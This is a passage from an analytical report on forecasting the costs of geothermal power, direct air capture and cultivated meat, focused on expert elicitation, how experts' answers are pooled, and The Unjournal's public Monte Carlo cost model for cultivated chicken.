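| 0 | $22.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 | $37.00 |
| 3 | $11.30 | $10.30 | $3.00 | $24.60 |
| 6 | $5.80 | $8.80 | $3.00 | $17.60 |

The plant's share of the total cost rises from about a third to a half, so the total falls more slowly with each doubling, as with wind power. Applying the initial overall rate of 13.5% throughout would give a cost of $15.50 after six doublings instead of $17.60.

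Sievert and colleagues checked the method against technologies whose later costs they knew. Mueller and colleagues report an overlap of 83–100% between projections and outcomes in this validation. This is encouraging, but overlap is a poor measure of precision because a very wide range can overlap with almost any outcome.

For geothermal power, the ratings give little reason to expect a rapid global fall in cost. Higher numbers mean more complexity or more customisation.

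| Design | Complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing plants | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced systems | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop systems | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs depend less on natural water flow but require more difficult drilling. Closed-loop systems, for example, need more than ten times the total drilling distance of existing plants. Mueller and colleagues conclude that experience rates will probably be similar to those of existing plants, though better rates are possible in places like the United States.

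Mueller and colleagues say their approach is more accurate than expert elicitation of costs. The evidence for this is limited, because nobody seems to have tested the two methods on the same new technology. Its ratings are themselves expert judgements, and people who work on a design may underestimate how much it will need to change from site to site.

### Two approaches to the cost of direct air capture

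Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the air with chemicals. Sievert and colleagues used the ratings to project the cost of capturing, transporting and storing the gas once the world has built enough plants to remove a billion tonnes a year. Costs are per tonne of carbon dioxide removed, after subtracting the process's own emissions.

| Design | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid solvent | $341 | $226–544 |
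| Solid sorbent | $374 | $281–579 |
| Weathering of calcium oxide | $371 | $230–835 |

In one study, experts who gave costs directly were more optimistic. *Expert insights into future trajectories* (2024) cites a 2021 elicitation by Shayegh and colleagues, in which 18 experts expected the cost of direct air capture to fall a lot but thought it could still be about twice the industry's target of $100 by mid-century. A cost of about $200 is below all three ranges above. A difference in scope could explain part of the gap, because Shayegh and colleagues asked about capture, while Sievert and colleagues also included transport and storage.

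*Expert insights into future trajectories* included storage in its elicitation. Between October 2022 and January 2023, researchers interviewed 21 specialists about costs in Europe in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The specialists expected costs to fall steeply from a high starting point, but their estimates varied greatly and did not converge for later years.

Another difference is that experts can give a cost for a particular year, which includes their view of how much companies will have built by then, while the ratings give a cost at a particular capacity. Someone else has to estimate when the world will reach that capacity. In the 2024 study, experts on direct air capture and on a related technology that burns plant material and stores the carbon expected the two together to remove only about half a billion tonnes a year by 2050. If they are right, Sievert and colleagues' costs apply to a later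 date, and direct air capture could cost even more in 2050.

A large gap between the two methods can still be useful. If experts expect a cost of $200 and the estimate from similar technologies is $350, an analyst can ask the experts which component they think will improve unusually fast.

### The 2022 cultivated-meat forecasts

For cultivated meat, the main forecasts old enough to compare with later events are those Rethink Priorities published in 2022. They cover production volume rather than cost, but the two are closely linked. Paid forecasters gave the probability that yearly sales would exceed 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 50 million tonnes by 2031, 2036 and 2051. In 2018, the world produced 346 million tonnes of conventional meat, excluding seafood, which is about seven times the highest threshold.

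The combined forecast gave a 9% chance of cultured meat sales above 50 million tonnes in 2051. The Unjournal published two evaluations of the work in 2025. One of them, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"* (Manheim, 2025), found the method sound but limited, and the presentation too pessimistic. Manheim objected that the 9% figure did not show how sharply the forecasters disagreed, as two of the six had given probabilities above 40%.

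The pooling rule contributed to this. Rethink Priorities converted the forecasts to odds and took their geometric mean, which gives more influence to probabilities near zero than a simple average does. For example, if two forecasters say 40% and four say 4%, this method gives 9.5%, while a simple average gives 16%.

Manheim also noted that the forecasters had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. In a table in their reference material, one published price for a growth factor was a thousand times too high. One author replied that this looked like a typing error and might have influenced the results a little, though it was unclear which forecasters had used the table.

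Manheim also objected that the forecasts ignored luxury products, which could make companies profitable long before they can compete with ordinary chicken. Electric cars followed this route, starting with an expensive sports car. But Manheim acknowledges that luxury sales would do little for animals unless they led to cheaper mass production. Vow, which sells luxury products such as foie gras, claims that it can make more than a tonne a week. Reaching 100,000 tonnes a year would take roughly 1,900 producers making a tonne a week.

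Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, argued that developments had already outpaced the forecasts. Regulators had approved at least eight products, total funding had passed $3 billion, and companies claimed costs below $20 per kilogram. The field also had more than 250 researchers, a milestone the forecasters had considered for 2036.

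The cost claims are the weakest part of this evidence. They include Pasitka and colleagues' estimate for a hypothetical plant, and the companies involved have an interest in reporting low costs. Rethink Priorities had already warned that companies' public predictions tended to be too optimistic.

Production has grown much more slowly than these other signs of progress. One of the forecasters had said he would change his mind if someone demonstrated production above 1,000 tonnes within two years. Three years later, nobody had done so. Manheim expected new factories, including one from Believer Meats, to provide important evidence over the following year, but Believer Meats has since shut down.

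So far, the pessimistic forecasts of volume look more accurate than the critics' hopes for rapid growth, though Manheim too expected sales to stay below 100,000 tonnes in 2031. Sales below that threshold would be only weak evidence about who was better calibrated. The forecasters gave a 15% chance of passing it, so that outcome would be only about 1.2 times as likely under their forecast as under one that gave 30%. The forecasts for 2051 can't be checked for another 25 years.

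The forecasts may also have affected the outcome. Manheim reports that they reduced philanthropic funding for cultivated meat, which would make low production more likely. If so, low sales in 2031 would be partly a result of the forecasts, and the sales figures alone would not show whether the technology was as unpromising as the forecasters thought.

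## Feeding elicited beliefs into a shared public model

Analysts who ask experts about the components of a cost need a model to turn the answers into a total. If the model is public, anyone can change an assumption and see how much the total changes.

### From inputs to a distribution of costs

The Unjournal has built a public model for cultivated chicken. For each kilogram of cells, it adds up the cost of growth medium, growth factors, the plant, overhead such as labour and maintenance, and other running costs such as power. The Unjournal sets out the equations, which in simplified form are:

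Medium = (1,000 / cell density) × media-use multiplier × price per litre

Growth factors = grams per kilogram of meat × price per gram

Plant = price of the plant × annual charge rate / kilograms produced per year

Cell density is in grams per litre, so 1,000 divided by the density gives the litres of tank needed to hold a kilogram of cells. The media-use multiplier is above 1 if fresh medium flows through the tank during the run, and can be below 1 if producers recycle medium.

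Nobody knows most of these inputs for 2036, so each has a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the cost, and repeats this many times. The table shows two runs with invented values.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Litres of medium per kg | 15 | 40 |
| Price of medium per litre | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Medium | $7.50 | $44.00 |
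| Growth factors | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Plant | $2.50 | $4.00 |
| Overhead | $3.50 | $4.00 |
| Other running costs | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Total per kg | $25.00 | $54.10 |

The Unjournal's model does 30,000 runs. The share of runs with a cost below $25 is the estimated probability that the cost will be below $25. With this many runs, the random error in this estimate is well under one percentage point, so more runs would add almost no precision. The ranges for the inputs are a far larger source of error.

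The same runs show which inputs matter most. For each input, the model compares the average cost in the 10% of runs where the input is highest with the average in the 10% where it is lowest. At the default settings, the difference is roughly $140 per kilogram for the price of growth factors and $41 for cell density. The Unjournal's *Model Limits & Critique* (2026) notes that these differences can overlap and shouldn't be added together. Finding each input's share of the total uncertainty would require a different calculation.

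### The inputs and the warning attached to them

The main ranges in The Unjournal's code are below. Each has a 90% chance of containing the input's value.

| Input | 90% range at the default settings |
|---|---|
| Cell density | 30–200 grams per litre |
| Media-use multiplier | 0.5–3 |
| Medium with hydrolysates (cheap protein digests) | $0.20–1.20 per litre |
| Medium with purified amino acids | $0.50–2.50 per litre |
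| Growth factors after a breakthrough | $10–1,000 per gram |
| Growth factors without a breakthrough | $500–50,000 per gram |
| Pharmaceutical-grade bioreactors | $50–500 per litre of capacity |
| Time to grow a batch | 0.5–5 days |
| Yearly return that investors require | 8–20% |

Two inputs are yes-or-no. In each run, the industry adopts hydrolysates with a base probability of 75%, and it finds a cheap way to make growth factors with a base probability of 50%. Treating growth factors this way makes sense because the possible breakthroughs are alternatives. If cells can make their own growth factors, producers gain nothing more from growing the proteins cheaply in tobacco plants.

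The model carries a prominent warning that it is largely AI-generated and that The Unjournal can't vouch for all the values. David Reinstein, who leads the project, told the workshop that the model had "largely been vibe-coded", meaning an AI system wrote much of the code from informal instructions. The Unjournal's slides described many inputs as placeholders awaiting expert input.

Readers can check the model because The Unjournal (2026) publishes its code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. They can also attach comments to any sentence or start a longer discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outside review has already led to one correction. Until April 2026, the model counted the cost of vitamins and minerals twice, because the price of the medium already included them.

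The main methodological critique also came from an AI system, ChatGPT, which The Unjournal asked to review the model. The Unjournal published the review with its own replies, in which it agreed that the model was good enough to support a discussion but not to serve as an authoritative estimate.

### What the workshop's answers would change

After the workshop, The Unjournal listed updating the model with participants' beliefs as a next step. The version online in June 2026 still used the model's own ranges. The table compares those ranges with the component costs in the answers The Unjournal published.

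| Cost per kg | Model's median | Model's average | Workshop answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $10 | $16 | $1, $4, $6, $8, $9, $28 |
| Growth factors | $1.50 | $20 | $0, $1, $5 |
| Plant | $2.50 | $4.50 | None |
| Overhead | $3.50 | $3.50 | None |
| Other running costs | $1.60 | $2 | None |

The averages add up to about $46 per kilogram, and growth factors are the largest part. Their median cost is low, but in the runs without a breakthrough they cost about $38 on average. Andrew Stout of Tufts expects that producers won't need growth factors at all in ten years, and Elliot Swartz of GFI expects them to add very little to the cost. If they are right, growth factors hardly matter, even though they are the model's most influential input, and research on them would be a poor use of money. But each respondent gave a single figure for growth factors. Someone who answers $1 could still think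 there is a 10% chance of $50, so the model needs a range from each expert.

The answers on productivity would have the opposite effect. The model's median density is 77 grams per litre and its median batch time is 1.6 days, so a cubic metre of tank produces about 49 kilograms of cells a day. Swartz expected 2.25 kilograms, Stefano Lattanzi of Bruno Cell expected 3, and Stout expected 37.5. The batch-time range, for which The Unjournal acknowledges it has no source, is a large part of why the plant looks so cheap.

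Swartz, Lattanzi and Stout are the only respondents who gave figures for medium, growth factors and productivity. The table shows the results of the model's equations with their central answers as inputs and every other input at its median.

| Cost per kg | Swartz | Lattanzi | Stout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $8 | $9 | $4 |
| Growth factors | $1 | $5 | $0 |
| Plant, from the stated productivity | $26 | $21 | $3 |
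| Overhead and other running costs | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Modelled total | $40 | $40 | $12 |
| Total the expert gave directly | $25 | $100 | $8 |

Swartz and Lattanzi gave totals $75 apart, but the model's total is the same for both. Their disagreement must come mostly from things the form didn't cover, such as the price of equipment, because scaffolds cost too little to explain it.

A mismatch between an expert's direct answer and the modelled total doesn't show which is wrong. The expert may have considered a cost that the model leaves out, or may never have worked out what their own productivity figure implies. The best response is to show the expert both totals and ask which inputs they would change. Replacing Swartz's direct answer with the modelled total would attribute equipment prices to Swartz that Swartz never gave.

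The modelled plant costs are uncertain too. At Swartz's productivity, a plant that makes 18,000 tonnes a year needs about 22 million litres of tanks. The model assumes that larger plants cost less per litre, so a plant this size costs less than half as much per litre as a one-million-litre plant. But tanks can't keep getting larger, so much of the plant would consist of copies of the same tank. Without the discount for size, Swartz's plant cost would be about $55 per kilogram instead of $26.

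The plant cost also depends on the return investors require. With the discount, Swartz's plant cost is about $20 per kilogram at a required return of 8% and $35 at 20%. The workshop form didn't ask about this return, which lenders and investors would probably estimate better than bioprocess engineers.

The Unjournal's *Simplest Model* already lets anyone replace its ranges for medium, growth factors and cell density with their own 80% intervals. However, the code treats zero as blank, so if Stout entered $0 for growth factors, the model would go back to its default, which averages about $19 per kilogram. The density box also refers users to the form question whose stored answers are productivity figures rather than densities. If Swartz's range of 1 to 3 kilograms per cubic metre per day were entered there as grams per litre, it would imply that a kilogram of cells needs hundreds of litres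 of tank.

### Combining experts before or after running the model

Morgan's warning about pooling inputs separately applies to any cost model that multiplies them. Combining the experts' inputs and running the model once can give a different result from running it for each expert and combining the totals.

Suppose expert A expects producers to use 20 litres of medium per kilogram at $0.10 per litre, for a cost of $2. Expert B expects 5 litres at $1, for a cost of $5. Averaging each input separately gives 12.5 litres at $0.55, or about $6.90, which is more than either expert's estimate. Averaging the two totals gives $3.50.

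The difference follows from a general rule:

Average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two inputs tend to be high together. Here it is −$3.375, because the expert who expects more litres also expects a lower price. This pattern may reflect real knowledge, since cells need more of a thin, cheap medium than of a rich, expensive one. Averaging the inputs first loses that connection and gives the cost of a process that neither expert described.

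The analyst can preserve the connection by drawing one expert at random for each run and using all of that expert's inputs. Half the runs then give $2 and half give $5. This produces the same distribution as running the model once per expert and combining the results in a linear pool. Separate runs also let readers see each expert's total and let the analyst try other pooling rules.

For a simple product, averaging on a log scale removes the problem. The geometric means are 10 litres and about $0.32, whose product is $3.16, the same as the geometric mean of $2 and $5. But a full cost model also adds costs together, so the order matters again.

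Averaging the workshop inputs from Swartz, Lattanzi and Stout gives a productivity of about 14 kilograms per cubic metre per day and a total cost of $21 per kilogram, while averaging their modelled totals gives $31. The totals differ mainly because plant cost rises steeply when productivity is low. Stout's high figure pulls the average productivity far above what Swartz and Lattanzi expect, so the $21 total leaves out most of the plant cost that their own figures imply.

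Keeping each expert's answers together requires everyone to answer every question, but six of the nine people with public answers skipped at least one of the three. The analyst would have to leave those six out or fill their gaps with the model's defaults, in which case part of each of their totals would reflect The Unjournal's opinion instead of the expert's.

### Why research on energy points the other way

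Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, studied the same choice and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that combining experts before putting the parts back together gives smaller, less variable errors. In their simulation the average difference could be small, but with real data it was large enough to matter for some decisions.

A companion thesis, *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities* (Olaleye, 2013), helps to explain the result. It considers technologies that must clear several hurdles, with experts giving a probability for each. Suppose a design has two hurdles and the true chance of clearing each is 50%, so the chance of clearing both is 25%. An optimist says 70% for each hurdle and a pessimist says 30%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 49% and 9%, which average 29%. Averaging the two experts' answers for each hurdle first gives 50%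 and 50%, which multiply to the correct 25%.

The two methods again differ by exactly the covariance, but here the covariance comes from error. The optimist is too high on both hurdles and the pessimist too low on both, so multiplying each person's answers compounds their bias. Averaging the answers for each hurdle before multiplying lets the errors cancel.

The better order therefore depends on why one expert's answers go together. Combining early makes sense when experts are making separate, imperfect estimates of the same facts, but when their inputs describe different processes that are each coherent, as with the thin and rich media, it creates a process nobody would build. Analysts can often avoid the choice by defining the process before they ask. If everyone estimates litres and price for the same medium, most of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

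Olaleye's thesis put experts' probabilities of success for solar power, carbon capture and nuclear power into a model that chooses which research projects to fund from a budget. The probabilities had a significant effect on the chosen projects. Combining them early had an advantage, and it tended to favour carbon capture over solar power. In a model of this kind, a small change in a probability may change nothing or may replace one project with another, so a difference that is small on average can still matter a great deal to a particular funder.

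### Inputs that rise and fall together

Connections between inputs matter even when a single expert supplies all the estimates. If hydrolysates work, companies may find it easier to borrow money, so cheap medium and cheap financing should often occur in the same run. A model that draws them independently will produce too few runs in which both go well or both go badly, and its range of total costs will be too narrow.

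The Unjournal's model handles this with a "maturity" factor between 0 and 1 for how developed the industry is. Each run draws one value. A higher value raises the chances of hydrolysates and of a growth factor breakthrough, increases the share of cheap custom bioreactors, and lowers the return that investors require. When maturity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of hydrolysates rises from 67.5% to 82.5%.

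The Unjournal describes the resulting correlation between the two technologies as moderate, but the equations give a correlation of only about 0.01. Maturity usually moves each adoption probability by only about five percentage points, and the switches then add far more randomness. The industry adopts both technologies in 34.7% of runs, compared with 34.4% if they were independent. The model therefore does little to prevent the mismatched outcomes that the factor is meant to rule out.

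A single factor also forces different kinds of progress to move together. The AI-written critique recommends separate factors for the biology, the supply of ingredients, and financing and regulation. The Unjournal's *Script* (2026), the text of an audio guide to the model, also calls the single factor a convenience and a known limitation. As a first step, The Unjournal plans to let users choose between independent, moderately linked and strongly linked inputs, which would show whether the choice affects the model's results.

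Cell density and the price of medium have the opposite problem. Dense cultures often need a richer and more expensive medium, especially in a fed-batch process, but the model draws the two independently. Some runs therefore combine very dense cells with very cheap medium, which may be impossible. With hydrolysates, the 90% range for medium cost is $1.60 to $38 per kilogram of meat. If density and price had a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, the range would narrow to about $2.10 to $28. Asking experts for this cost directly, as The Unjournal did, avoids the problem because they can account for the connection.

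### Experts who have already seen the model

Elicited beliefs and a model are useful checks on each other only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the model gives $30 per kilogram and an expert's own evidence points to $50. The expert sees the model's figure, gives both figures equal weight and reports $40. If the analyst then averages the model's $30 with the expert's $40, the result is $35, which gives the model three-quarters of the weight instead of the half the analyst intended.

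This could have happened at the workshop, where the opening slides showed a chart of the model's results, with costs from under $20 to over $100 per kilogram. An informal session two days earlier included a tour of the model, but the public answers don't show who had used it. Experts and the model also rely on some of the same studies, especially Humbird's, so they can share errors even if an expert has never opened it.

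Such influence can be hard to trace. The simpler version of the model, for example, starts with a 20% chance of a fed-batch process, 50% of perfusion and 30% of continuous production. Swartz's published answers to the same question are identical. This may be a coincidence, The Unjournal may have adopted Swartz's answer, or Swartz may have seen those figures as defaults and left them alone. No note beside the sliders gives the source of the numbers. If an analyst now updated the model with Swartz's answer, the figures would stay the same, and it could look as if an expert had independently confirmed the defaults.

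An expert may copy a figure from the shared model, and that figure would then count twice when the answer is fed back in. To reduce this risk, analysts can collect answers before showing experts the model, ask each expert whether they have already used it, and ask for the evidence behind each answer.

### Participants' criticisms

Several participants thought the model used the wrong measures. Jordi Morales-Dalmau of Cultimate Foods called cell density "meaningless" as a standalone number, because a company can reach a very high density by using a thousand times more of some expensive input. Swartz preferred measuring protein to counting cells, because cells vary in size. Claire Bomkamp, also of GFI, suggested measuring the volume of cells per millilitre.

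Bert Frohlich, a consultant who has written cost analyses, proposed a performance-to-cost ratio, the amount of material a process makes divided by the cost of its equipment. Suppose one process reaches 100 grams per litre every ten days in tanks that cost $500,000 per cubic metre, and another reaches 50 grams per litre every four days in tanks that cost $200,000 per cubic metre. For each $1,000 of equipment, the first makes about 7 kilograms a year and the second about 23, so ranking them by density would put them in the wrong order.

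The ratio leaves out the cost of medium by design, so it can't replace the total cost. But it would have shown that the model's productivity figure was optimistic, and experts could use it to state the plant cost, which none of the workshop's answers included.

Natalie Rubio of Tufts warned that one general model may not suit every type of cell, because producing fat can look different from producing muscle. The Good Food Institute (2025) similarly notes that existing cost models may not represent muscle and fat cells or perfusion. It proposes modelling both the performance and the cost of a process. One solution would be to keep the same equations but give each cell type its own inputs, so that an expert on fat cells would no longer have to guess an average across products.

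Better equations won't help much without data. Swartz told the workshop that there is very little information on equipment costs or on how much capital a facility of a given size needs. It is also unclear whether companies should build larger tanks or more small ones. Swartz also raised the lack of published figures on how much feed cells need, which directly affects the medium cost.

Another gap is how much cultivated meat a product must contain to taste good. The model's default blend is 25% cells and 75% plant-based filler, with filler costing $3 per kilogram. If cells cost $40 per kilogram, this blend costs $12.25 per kilogram, while a blend with 10% cells costs $6.70. Matt McNulty of Tufts argued that the field hasn't specified which attributes the final product needs. Until it does, a forecast of cell cost can't show whether products will be affordable.

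The model also leaves out some costs. It has no separate line for albumin, transferrin and insulin, proteins that many growth media contain. On its critique page, The Unjournal estimates that they cost about $1 per kilogram of meat in efficient conditions and $5 to $50 in bad ones. The model doesn't include batches lost to contamination either. The code for the simpler version has a line for contract manufacturers' fees, but sets it to zero.

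Swartz thought cost was too big a question for one workshop and suggested separate workshops on media, bioprocess and product design. This would also suit elicitation, because each panel could estimate the inputs it knows best.

### When better information is worth paying for

Ranking the inputs shows which ones affect the cost most, but a donor needs to know which ones could change a decision. The value of information is how much better the donor can expect to do by learning something before choosing. It is zero if the donor would make the same choice whatever they learned.

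Suppose a donor can give $100,000 to either corporate campaigns for chickens or cultivated meat. The campaigns would do 100 units of good. Cultivated meat would do 200 units if the technology can become cheap and none otherwise. The donor thinks there is a 40% chance that it can become cheap, so giving to cultivated meat would do 80 units of good on average, and the donor chooses the campaigns.

If the donor could first learn whether cultivated meat can become cheap, they would fund it in the 40% of cases where it can and fund campaigns in the rest. The expected benefit would be 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100, or 140 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 units, the same benefit as spending $40,000 on campaigns.

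Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose a pilot project gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the technology can become cheap. A favourable result would occur 44% of the time and raise the chance of cheap cultivated meat to 73%. The donor would then switch to cultivated meat, which would be worth 145 units on average. After an unfavourable result, the donor would stay with campaigns. The expected benefit across both results is 120 units, so the pilot is worth up to $20,000. If the pilot were right only 60% of the time, a favourable result would raise the chance to just 50%. Cultivated meat would then be no better than campaigns, so the pilot would be worth nothing.

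The answer depends on the donor's initial beliefs. If "cheap" means below $25 per kilogram, the linear pool of the workshop's answers gives a 44% chance and the logarithmic pool gives 28%. Perfect information would be worth $44,000 under the linear pool and $28,000 under the logarithmic pool. A funder who uses a pooled distribution should check whether the recommended study still looks worthwhile under another reasonable pooling rule.

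Public information can be worth more because several donors can use the same result. If ten donors faced this choice, the 80% accurate pilot would be worth up to $200,000 to them together, although none would pay that much alone. A shared model helps such a group agree on which study to fund. For cultivated meat, a survey of equipment prices and achieved productivity looks like a good candidate, because Swartz's productivity figure changes the model's plant cost tenfold and nobody at the workshop gave a price for the plant.

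### What a public model should record

A published model can change after people have cited it. The Unjournal's technical page still lists older ranges than the code uses, including $1 to $4 per litre for medium with purified amino acids and a multiplier of 1 to 10. Someone who rebuilt the model from that page would get a median cost for that medium of about $82 per kilogram of meat, while the current code gives about $18.

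The model lets users copy a link to their scenario, but the link stores only the settings that differ from the defaults. If The Unjournal changes a default, an old link will open a different scenario with no sign of the change. Downloading the settings and all 30,000 results is safer, but the settings file doesn't include the model's version number.

*Cultivated meat model*, another public project, is designed to prevent some of these problems. It stores each number once, in a single file, with a label that gives its source. The cost equation also appears only once, and every part of the model uses it. By contrast, The Unjournal maintains versions of its model in three programming languages, so someone can easily correct one and miss the others.

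If a model uses expert beliefs, its records should also include:

- **The question:** the exact wording, units and definitions that the expert saw, with a version number.
- **The date:** when the expert answered, and whether this was before or after the workshop or a major publication.
- **The respondent:** their type of expertise, any financial interest, and whether they had already used the model. The Unjournal has promised to report different groups of experts separately.
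- **The raw answer:** the figures and reasons exactly as given, including blanks. A fitted curve, an invented interval or a default used to fill a gap should have its own label.
- **The combination:** the pooling rule, the weights, and whether the analyst combined the experts before or after running the model.

If Stout corrected the formula, a later analyst could use these records to replace Stout's medium cost, rerun the model and see how much of the change came from that one answer. Without the raw answers, the analyst would have to repeat the whole elicitation.
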